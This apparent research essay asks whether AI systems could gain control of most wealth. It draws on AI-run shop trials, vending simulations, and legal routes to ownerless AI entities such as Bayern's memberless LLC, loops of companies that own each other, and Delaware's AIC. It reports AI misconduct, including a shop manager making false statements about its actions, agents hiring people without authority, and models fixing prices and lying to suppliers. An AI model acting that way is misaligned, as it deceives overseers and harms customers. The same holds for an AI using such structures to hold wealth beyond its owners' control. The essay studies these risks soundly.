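Christiano's objection holds against the story as Critch told it, because Critch never identifies a decision by which a firm that serves its owners would turn against them, and competition alone does not produce one. But the objection depends on AI systems reliably doing what their owners want, and it is hard to know whether a company's systems do this once its board has stopped checking. Critch does give a believable reason why boards might stop. Beren goes further and expects people to lose out by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they own all the capital at the start and the rule of law survives. The exchange between Critch and Christiano does not establish this stronger claim.

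Even if Christiano is right, the protection covers only shareholders, because a firm that serves its owners perfectly has no particular reason to serve anyone else.

### From a vending machine to a shop

All of this assumes AI that can run a company. The best-documented attempts are very small, and most of them involve a start-up called Andon Labs. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page gives its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The start-up earns its money by testing AI models for their makers, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, so its founders have some stake in the subject seeming important.

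In 2025, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The journalist Al-Sibai reported that the first trial lasted a month. According to the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the model owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on the office chat system. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* reports that the model emailed people to fill the shelves because it couldn't do so itself.

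In the first phase, the AI running the business lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better. Newer models had a customer database, a list of what each item had cost and a browser for comparing suppliers, though a person still had to approve every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the AI to look up prices and delivery times before it promised a customer anything.

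Anthropic also put a second AI, called Seymour Cash, in charge of the AI shopkeeper as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it turned them down. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Some nights the two AIs sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash's management.

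Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Neither saw a problem with a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below the minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Shared weaknesses matter for Critch's boards because an obvious remedy for slow human supervision is to have one AI check another, and two copies of the same system may miss the same mistakes.

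Anthropic blames many of these failures on training models to be helpful, which makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. This is almost the opposite of the single-minded company Leggett describes, but it is no safer for the owner. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing the machine got it to give away its entire stock.

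### Luna and Mona

In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco with human staff and an AI manager called Luna. According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), Luna in effect acts as the chief executive and decides what to sell and at what price. Andon Labs committed to a lease of $7,500 a month and gave Luna a budget of $100,000. The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. By September, the budget was down to $60,000.

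A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers. To buy a can of soda, the reporter had to order it by telephone from Luna, which at first took the brand name Olipop for a lollipop. Luna also kept asking staff to remove a built-in electrical cover from the floor because it mistook the cover for a loose coaster. One clerk called Luna a decent manager that was flexible about time off, but also said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Luna made false statements about its actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

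Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the café's first AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) said that the café had lost 6,000 over a few months (he didn't give the currency) and that both it and the San Francisco shop were generally doing badly.

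Google's Gemini ran the café during those months and once agreed to a 99% discount. Andon Labs then replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better and was much harder to cheat. But the café was still losing money, even on a chart that left out fixed costs. The comparison also wasn't fair, because Gemini had managed the unusual weeks after the opening. GPT-5.5 made a mistake that a new human manager would probably have avoided. When Andon Labs asked whether the opening hours were right, GPT-5.5 found no past sales outside those hours and concluded that they were ideal, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

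Petersson nonetheless says that AI now runs real businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Whether that is true depends on what counts as a decision. In August 2026, Luna dismissed a human worker for the first time, after the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had by then lost track of the lateness policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed it and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay whatever Luna decides. So Luna has part of the control, while people keep the title and the benefit.

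### Simulated businesses

A real shop provides only one case, but researchers can run a simulated shop through the same year many times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of Andon Labs, describes a simulated vending machine for which an AI has to order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. Each task is easy, but a run involves more than 20 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and models often lose track of what they are doing. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version covers a full simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, and averages each model's score over five runs.

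The newest models are not always the best at running a business. In the ranking that Petersson presented in mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first, ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse. Petersson attributed this to Anthropic dropping a part of its training meant to teach business skills. If that is right, business skill does not simply come with greater general ability, and developers can add or remove it.

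Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August on a contest in which three newer models ran competing vending machines on the same street for a simulated year and could email one another under false names. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average final balance of $11,182. The models began to coordinate their prices once they learned they were competing, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

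This is a small test of Critch and Christiano's disagreement. The machines found ways to cooperate at the customers' expense without being told to, much as Critch expected. But one of them broke the agreement when it could gain by doing so, as Christiano would have predicted. Other models have been more persistent. In separate simulations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

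A human owner might welcome the extra profit or be horrified, so this behaviour could be a failure of alignment or a faithful pursuit of the owner's worst instructions. The simulation may also partly explain it. In one case Petersson described, Fable considered refusing to refund a faulty item because the customer was not real and could not be harmed. Andon Labs now starts the simulation from a copy of a real business's records, which seems to make models less likely to treat it as a test.

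### Has an AI-run firm beaten a human-run one?

Whether machines can run a simulated firm well depends on the standard used to judge them. On the original Vending-Bench, the best models of 2025 earned thousands of dollars on average, against $844 for a human baseline, according to IntuitionLabs, but that baseline was not hard to beat. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy in the second version could earn roughly $63,000 in a year, far more than models were making when that version came out.

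In *MerchantBench*, by contrast, AI models did much worse than people at running a simulated online shop for a year. The simulation uses records of 98,843 real products, and the AI has to follow individual orders whose problems may only show up much later. Eight models played it in 48 runs, and the best combination of model and software ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. People may have done better because of the delays, since a manager who doesn't revisit an old decision can't learn that it was wrong.

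None of these experiments with real businesses shows an AI-run firm beating a comparable human-run one. The strongest claim is about vending machines, which Petersson says he doesn't think humans can run much better, but no human ran a matching machine for comparison. He thinks AI could run something like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. But larger businesses have to keep track of many people's requests, which vending machines mostly avoid. When about 25 journalists at *Fortune* sent requests to another of Andon Labs' agents, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and then bought everything the night before the deadline.

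In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, an agent with access to email, phone and banking, and said it can run any company. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list, but it could produce evidence from many more kinds of business. Petersson also suggests that large companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. That would be a much better test than an empty shop, because the AI and the human managers would face the same customers and suppliers.

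A company might hand over its decisions before the AI won such a comparison, if the AI did nearly as well as the managers and cost much less. Andon Market has not reached that point either, since its sales do not cover the cost of running Luna.

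## Can an AI system own anything today?

No country's law treats an AI system as an owner. Legally, it is something that people or companies own or license, and what it earns belongs to whoever operates it. When Luna, the AI manager of the shop in San Francisco, sells a candle, the money belongs to Andon Labs. If the candle causes a fire in a customer's flat, the customer would sue Andon Labs.

PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* points out that contract law generally requires the parties to be legal persons. A legal person is either a human being or a juristic person such as a company, and software is neither. Courts therefore attribute a deal that software makes to whoever deployed the software. In 2025, a US appeals court used similar reasoning when it ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had tried to register the copyright in a picture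 with an AI system as its only author. One of the court's reasons was that copyright belongs to the author from the start, and a machine cannot own property.

An AI system can still get hold of wealth by working through something the law does recognise as an owner, or by keeping assets where the law has trouble reaching them.

### Wallets that an agent operates

A digital-currency wallet is essentially a secret number called a private key. The network accepts any payment validly signed with that key, whether a person or a program signed it. An AI agent with the key can therefore receive and spend money without a bank account or a name.

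Suppose a programmer gives an agent a wallet containing $1,000 and tells it to pay its own running costs by translating documents. The programmer has title to the money and to whatever the agent earns. The agent controls the wallet from day to day, but the programmer can end that control by using a second copy of the key or switching off the server. The programmer also gets the benefit, at least once there is a profit to take out.

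If the programmer deletes the second copy of the key and walks away, it becomes unclear who owns the money. Property law usually gives abandoned things to the first person who takes possession of them, but nobody can take possession of this money without the key. The agent now controls the money, and no person benefits from it. This is about as close as an AI can come to holding wealth of its own without legal support, and the arrangement is fragile. The agent still needs somebody's computers to run on. Companies that issue dollar-backed digital currencies can freeze the coins at any address, and the agent cannot sue a thief who copies the key.

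Truth Terminal, an AI that posts on social media, is the best-known rich chatbot, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of its wallet. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and strangers sent it tokens that were soon worth more than a million dollars.

Some simpler software already has no owner. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes digital coins to hide where they came from. The service ran partly on programs that nobody could change or switch off. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that these programs were not property, because nobody could own them, so the Treasury's power to block property did not cover them. The programs were not AI, and the coins inside still belonged to the people who had deposited them. But a government that wants to freeze an AI's assets may similarly find that its powers apply only to property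 that has an owner.

### Trusts and foundations

In a trust, a trustee holds title to assets and must use them for a beneficiary. An AI cannot be a trustee or a beneficiary, because a trustee must be able to own things and a beneficiary must be able to sue the trustee. But some trusts serve a purpose instead of a person. Many American states allow a trust for the care of a pet, and some offshore jurisdictions allow one for almost any lawful purpose.

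Someone might set up a trust of this kind to keep a particular AI running. The trustee would hold title to the assets, control them and use them for the AI's upkeep. The trustee could ask the AI for advice on every investment, but a court could remove a trustee who stopped exercising any judgement.

A foundation is a legal person with assets and a purpose but no owners. A Cayman Islands foundation company doesn't need members, as long as somebody supervises it. The foundation owns its assets, and its directors control them for its stated purpose. So some legal systems already allow wealth that no human owns, but they still require someone to be in charge of it.

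### Companies without members

In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American company law already offers a way to do without the person in charge. The argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. An LLC's internal rules are mostly whatever its members put in an operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

1. A woman forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
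2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a certain AI system decides.
3. She transfers the AI system and some money to the LLC.
4. She resigns, and nobody takes her place.

The LLC now owns the AI that controls it. The AI is still not a legal person, but it can act through the LLC, which is one. No members are left to receive the profits, so these go toward whatever the operating agreement or the AI's goals specify.

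The fourth step is the doubtful one because, under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule, because the statute does not list it among the rules that an agreement may not change. If that argument failed, two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so neither would lack a member.

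Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, answered that courts would not read the statutes this way. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, so it would be odd for it to govern a company without members, and legislators plainly did not mean to create ownerless companies run by software. In practice, an American company also needs a human contact to get a tax number, and banks want to know who controls their customers. A hired front man could meet both requirements, but that person could then make trouble for the company.

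The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument in 2018 and found it alarming. LoPucki expected "algorithmic entities", legal entities with no human controller, to do best in crime and terrorism, because there would be nobody to send to prison. An AI could also trade under a company's name without revealing that it was an AI. LoPucki doubted that any government could stop this, because American states often do not know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and states compete for their fees.

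One objection is that criminals already use shell companies, and that a person who sets up an AI-run company to commit crimes is as guilty as one who hires a gang. Unlike an anonymous wallet, a registered company also has an address and assets that a court can seize, so an AI that intended to commit crimes might choose not to use a company.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The objection about seizable assets is now part of the case for a new kind of company. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail and that AI-run businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They would rather give these businesses a legal form so that there is something to sue. John Nay runs Norm Ai and co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents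 an AI from running a company with no human in charge. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that the plan's two advocates are the official who would run it and the founder of the firm building it.

Hadfield and Koh, who ask what institutions a market full of AI agents would need, give some support to the idea that contracts alone won't be enough. A designer can't specify everything an agent should want, just as a contract can't cover every possible event, so with AI agents, they write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Agents may also be able to alter their own memories and goals. Both problems make it hard to hold an agent to a promise, whereas a registered company with money in it can at least be found.

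Delaware's choice matters more than most because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, whose manager is an AI agent working without routine human supervision.

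An AIC has exactly one member, who puts in the money and is entitled to the profits. The company holds title to its property and the agent has everyday control, but the member has ultimate control, with the power to dissolve the company at any time, read all its records and change how the agent works. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at its agent's direction, but under the draft only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights.

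The draft rules out Bayern's method, since an AIC dissolves when it has no member and the operating agreement cannot change this. One AIC also cannot be the member of another. But a longer loop might still work, because the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC and no clause forbids an AIC from owning that LLC. The AIC would then own the company that owns it, and no person would own either one.

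At first, officials would probably catch such a loop, because AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, would decide whom to admit. Applicants would have to show they can switch their agent off. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole programme could last up to 30. An AIC would have to tell everyone it deals with that it is a temporary test that Delaware does not endorse. But Patibanda-Sanchez told Spotlight Delaware she wants to move the AIC into ordinary law if the trial goes well, and the committee might then not be there to check for loops.

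Within the sandbox, an AIC could do almost any lawful business except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, the bill's main drafter, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said "fair enough" but did not believe any company would try. The public might not learn much about the tests, because the records companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

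Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. Courts would also presume that an agent knew whatever it could work out from its data and training, and that it intended whatever consequences a sensible person would have foreseen.

The most disputed part is the protection for the member, who normally doesn't have to pay the AIC's debts if the AIC has enough capital. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker found this protection too generous.

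The member's protection from the AIC's debts may be weaker than it looks. One clause frees the member from those debts, but another requires the member to keep topping up the AIC's capital, and creditors can enforce that duty. An AIC is adequately capitalised only if its assets exceed its liabilities by a set minimum. If it lost a lawsuit for $50 million, it would fail that test, and the member might have to pay in enough to pass it again, which would be close to unlimited liability. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

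As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature. Its supporters expect it to be introduced in 2027. To pass, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house. In October, James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee in the US House of Representatives, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such projects.

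Delaware's motives fit LoPucki's prediction about competition between states. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would bring in more. Delaware's governor replied "On it!" after the billionaire Mark Cuban called in April for a state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency.

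### Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm?

Limited liability lets people invest in a business without risking their homes. People harmed by the business bear some of the cost, but a company with plenty of assets can usually compensate them and has a reason to be careful. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI-run companies would disrupt this arrangement, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

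Such companies cost almost nothing to create. Suppose a firm has $10 million and 100 delivery robots, and one robot causes an injury that costs $5 million. The firm can pay in full. If the owner had put each robot in its own company with $100,000, the victim would get $100,000 and the other 99 companies would keep operating. Owners split up their businesses this way long before AI. In a 1966 New York case, a taxi owner had ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and the state's highest court would not make the owner pay merely because the business was divided this way. But each extra company used to require more paperwork and more managers. If AI did the paperwork and the managing, an owner could have thousands of companies, and a capital requirement for each would do little good.

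Insurance is the usual remedy for thinly funded companies, but it works badly if they all run on the same AI model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs $1 million. If the accidents are independent, there are about ten a year, and an insurer can cover them by charging each company a little over $10,000. If they all come from one defect in the shared model, there may be no accidents for 99 years and then 1,000 at once. The average cost is the same, but an insurer that collects about $10 million a year can't suddenly pay $1 billion.

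Only the model's developer is well placed to prevent that kind of failure, and Zucca says that developers now bear a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. A developer would have enough reason to be careful only if it bore nearly all the losses that the companies using the model cannot pay. For comparison, a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors must keep at least 5% of the risk.

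Stricter capital rules might not help prevent the rarest failures. Insurers, for example, may have to hold enough capital to survive all but one year in 200. If a shared failure happens once in 300 years, the rule gives them almost no reason to prevent it. Zucca would therefore add up the liabilities of all the companies one owner controls, and would make developers liable for defects and require them to hold capital to pay for them. Delaware's draft does neither. Its committee could refuse an applicant who wanted a thousand AICs, but again only while the sandbox lasts.

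### Argentina's non-human corporation

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to reform the companies law, which Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* summarises. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. Such a corporation could sign contracts and hold assets, with or without human shareholders, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

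Its most autonomous version follows the model of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules and funds are kept in programs on a blockchain. This version still needs a human legal representative, who signs whatever requires a person's signature, and a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Fossaceca, in *Algocracia y DAO*, adds that an administrator would be responsible for harm they cause through deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power or breach of the law.

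These people give creditors someone to pursue, but their roles don't entitle them to the profits. If the corporation has no shareholders and its rules name no one else, it has no residual claimant. The company would own the assets, the AI would control them, and the profits would stay in the company. That is machine-held wealth, even if a human signs the paperwork. Argentina would require human signatories but no owner, whereas Delaware would require a human-side owner but no human manager.

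It is less clear who would want to set up such a company. El Cronista asks whether an AI could pay in the first 25% of the capital from its own funds or would always need a human to supply it. A human founder who took no shares would be giving the money away and accepting unlimited liability. Ordinary investors would ask for shares, and the company would then have owners. The ownerless version would appeal mostly to philanthropists, enthusiasts and people with something to hide. But once it was running, it could fund itself from its profits, and the promoter's liability for its formation might not cover what it did ten years later.

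Replying to President Javier Milei, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal status would give non-human agents an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems, according to PYMNTS. A bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies would modernise the same companies law but require identifiable people to be responsible. The government's reform last had reported progress in June, when the minister Federico Sturzenegger presented it to a Senate committee, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026).

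### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have instead moved to deny AI systems legal personhood. The latest proposal, reported in September 2026, comes from the Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

| State | Status | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or parts of the environment |
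| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Counting AI as a "person" under state law |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Any government body granting or recognising legal personhood for AI |
| Ohio | Bill introduced in 2025 | AI being a legal person, owning property, marrying, or serving as a company's director, officer or manager |
| Kentucky | Bill announced in 2026 | Treating AI as a person, or using it as a shield from criminal liability |

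The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah would not obviously stop Bayern's method or an AIC, because in both the legal person is the company and the AI only runs it. Ohio's bill would go further by barring an AI from being the manager, but a human manager who signed whatever the AI decided would satisfy it. States also generally let companies from other states do business and leave those companies' internal affairs to the state that registered them, so a company that could not form in Ohio might form in Delaware and still do business in Ohio. LoPucki also worries about this, and only federal law could easily deal with it.

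### Does legal title matter?

Machines probably own no wealth in law today. No AI system can own anything in its own name, no court has accepted a company without members as a way for an AI to hold property, and the Delaware and Argentine proposals are not in force. Machines may in practice hold a few abandoned wallets, but these are a tiny part of the world's wealth.

Control can pass to machines without any of this. Suppose the member of an AIC never looks at its records and approves every proposal to reinvest the profits. If she changes her mind, she can still dissolve the company and take what is left, and a court will order its bank and landlord to cooperate. If the company had no member, the court would protect it from her and the police would remove her from its building, even if she had built the company.

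An owner's legal title gives her less control over a company if it runs the town's waterworks and nobody else knows how, because dissolving the company would cut off her own water. People can lose control while they still own everything, like the boards that 80,000 Hours describes.

As long as a person is entitled to the profits, an AI that turns $1 million into $1 billion makes that person a billionaire. Wealth legally held by machines can grow only if someone first gives assets to an entity without owners and a legislature or court lets that entity keep them.

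## How could the machine share of wealth grow to a majority?

Suppose the law does allow ownerless, AI-run entities, and they start with 0.1% of the world's wealth. Whether they end up with most of it depends on how fast their wealth grows compared with everyone else's. If theirs grows by 12% a year and people's by 2%, they will eventually hold more than people do, even though people get richer every year.

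### The arithmetic of shares

Call machine-held wealth M and human-held wealth H. Each grows at its return minus whatever its holders spend, pay out or lose to taxes. If M grows faster than H by a gap of d, the ratio between them grows at the rate d:

M/H = (M/H at the start) × e^(d × years)

People start with 999 times as much wealth as machines, so the two shares are equal once e^(d × years) reaches 999. The natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so this takes about 6.9/d years.

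| Gap in growth rates | Years until machines hold 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 58 | 118 | 173 | 228 |
| 10 percentage points | 23 | 47 | 69 | 91 |
| 30 percentage points | 8 | 16 | 23 | 30 |

If machines start with a thousandth of the world's wealth, they hold less than a tenth of it for about two-thirds of the time they take to reach half. A small share is therefore not very reassuring if machine wealth is growing much faster than human wealth. The gap between the two growth rates matters much more than the starting share. Starting with a millionth instead of a thousandth would only double the time machines take to reach half.

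For machines to come to own most wealth, their wealth must keep growing faster than people's. If people's wealth grows by 2% a year and machines' by 32%, total wealth is growing by 17% a year when the two are equal. That is close to the 18% in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI case, but far above growth in today's economy. A gap of 4 percentage points between the two rates would not require such fast total growth.

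### Why machine-held wealth might grow faster

Machines do not have to be better investors. Suppose people and ownerless entities both earn 7% on their wealth and pay 1% of it in tax. People spend another 4% on living, so their wealth grows by 2%. The entities have already deducted electricity and repairs from their returns and have nothing else to buy, so theirs grows by 6%. The gap is 4 points, and parity takes 173 years. (People who can save part of their wages will do better than this, but that help ends if wages collapse.)

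If returns after tax rose from 6% to 50%, the gap between the growth rates of machine and human wealth would depend on how much people spent. If they still spent 4% of their wealth each year, the gap would stay at 4 points. If they still spent two-thirds of their income, it would widen to 33 points, and machines would reach parity in about 21 years. Christiano estimated that people who spend a little more than others lose ground only slowly, but he assumed that they save 95% of their income.

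Korinek suggests that machines may also be more patient than people. He says saving could suit them better because the things they need get cheaper faster than the things people need. If computing equipment falls in price by 20% a year, an AI that waits a year can buy 25% more of it with the same money, while a person who waits a year to buy bread makes no similar gain.

Human fortunes also pass to heirs, while an ownerless entity has none. Alexander points out in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten) that if a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. Dividing a fortune does not reduce people's total wealth, but an heir who squanders it might. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to respond by setting up trusts that keep their descendants from spending the money quickly.

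They also expect charitable foundations to hold a growing share of wealth. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, which would hardly slow the growth of a foundation earning 50% a year. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, finds it funny that they consider charitable trusts, but not AI systems, as growing owners of capital. The two could overlap, because the wealth of a foundation run by an AI that nobody can dismiss counts as machine-held.

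Differences in attitude to risk can make some people's wealth grow faster than others', even when everyone has access to the same investments and saves everything. Suppose that once a year, anyone can make a bet with even odds that pays back either three times the stake or nothing. A person who always stakes everything will soon be bankrupt. One who always stakes 5% of their wealth will see it grow by about 2% a year in the long run, and one who stakes 25% will get about 6%. A stake of 25% gives the fastest long-run growth, and the formula for finding that stake is called the Kelly rule. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth eventually goes to those who invest roughly by this rule. Software can keep applying the rule after a run of losses that would scare off many people, but people can use the same software.

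Finally, machines might earn more on each investment than people do. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors can rarely buy into them. An AI that runs such a company would know the company's prospects better than any outsider.

### What would slow it down or stop it

None of this creates machine-held wealth if people own the AI-run company, even if the company reinvests everything it earns. M grows only from the returns that ownerless entities keep.

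Competition may equalise returns. Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten sets out the argument that if everyone can get equally good AI investment advice, they will all earn the same return and shares of wealth will stay roughly fixed. Equal returns would close only part of the gap, since machines in the example above gained 4 points a year on people while earning the same return.

Ownerless entities can also fail. If 3% of their wealth went to human creditors each year, a gap of 10 points between the annual growth rates of machine and human wealth would shrink to 7 points or less. A government could confiscate 90% of machine-held wealth once, but if the law still let machines accumulate wealth, a 10-point gap would return them to their earlier position in only about 23 years.

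A yearly levy on machine-held wealth equal to the gap in growth rates would hold the machines' share constant. Suppose machines and people each have 100, and machine-held wealth grows by 12% a year and human-held wealth by 2%. A levy of 10% of the machines' initial wealth leaves both with 102 after a year, as long as the government spends the money on something like hospitals. If it gives the money to people who save all of it, a levy of 5% is enough, because both then have 107. A levy too low to hold the machines' share constant would still slow its growth. At 6%, with the revenue spent, the gap falls to 4 points, and the machines' share takes 173 years instead of 69 to grow from 0.1% to half. The 10% levy would be a very heavy tax, because it would take five-sixths of the income from wealth that earns 12%.

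### Would owning capital protect people?

If machines can do all paid work, people without property depend on somebody's goodwill. Property owners seem much safer. L Rudolf L (2024) argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that those with significant capital when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage.

Talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outdone it. Talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than their pay. But an AI researcher can be copied for anyone with enough computers to run it. By this argument, the rich could then buy almost any result they wanted, and no poor newcomer could beat them by being cleverer. According to a comment under L Rudolf L's essay, influence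 might still shift slowly towards owners who are more willing to wait.

Trammell and Patel also expect ownership to last, but relatively few people own the kind of capital that matters most in their forecast. The richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, while the bottom half hold 1%. Many families' main asset is a house, which isn't used to make robots or run data centres. Small savers might still do well if returns were high enough. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments that grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of that income would have $25 million a year later.

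Critics object to the forecast's assumption that people will remain the owners of capital. Zvi argues that AI systems that pursue the best returns would get them, so if the law let AI own capital, AI would end up with all of it. This conclusion holds only if AI systems keep what they earn.

Zvi also doubts that property rights would survive such a change. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or company, and that its enforcement depends on the state's power. It argues that economists should say whether AIs own capital in their models. Patel has since accepted part of this, writing in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that humanity's whole stake depends on the survival of laws, contracts and property rights. Guive Assadi, a guest on AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), thinks AI systems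 would respect the property even of people who did no work, because seizing it might disrupt capital markets.

### How owners could lose ground peacefully

Beren expects people's share to shrink even if they start with all the capital and the law protects them, because rapid growth creates new kinds of capital. Before the industrial revolution, capital was mostly farmland. Afterwards, the best returns came from factories and railways, and many of the people who built them had started with little.

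People would struggle to protect their share of wealth by owning a small part of everything. Ordinary index funds buy large, established companies, but much of the growth in a period of rapid change comes from new ones. Even today, nobody can buy a stake in every start-up in Silicon Valley. Many successful firms also fund their growth from their own profits, so they need little outside money.

Owners also find it hard to charge the right price for something when they don't understand its new use. Suppose a field earns its owner $100 a year in rent from a farmer, but an industrialist could build a factory there that earns $1,000 a year before rent. If the landowner doesn't know this, a rent of $200 looks excellent, and the industrialist keeps $800. In the same way, someone might lend an ownerless AI-run firm $1 million at 10% interest without knowing that the firm can earn 40% on it. After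 a year, the firm can repay the loan with interest and keep $300,000.

Beren calls this a leak, and argues that even a leak of 1% in each round of growth eventually leaves the original owners with almost nothing. That is correct, but the time it takes depends heavily on the size of the leak and the rate of return. Suppose all wealth earns 5% a year, everyone reinvests, and 1% of people's returns leak to machines. Machines would then hold half of all wealth after about 1,400 years. If half of people's returns leak, it would take 28 years. If the leak is 1% but wealth earns 50% a year, it would take about 140 years.

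Beren thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates. But the rest goes to other people, namely founders, workers and customers. Machines would get it only if they replaced those people and could keep what they earned. The lender in the example could have prevented the leak by buying the firm's shares, if the firm had any to sell. Beren's argument therefore gives people good reason to worry about ownerless firms, but much less reason to worry about AI-run firms with human shareholders.

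### Testing the comparison with the aristocracy

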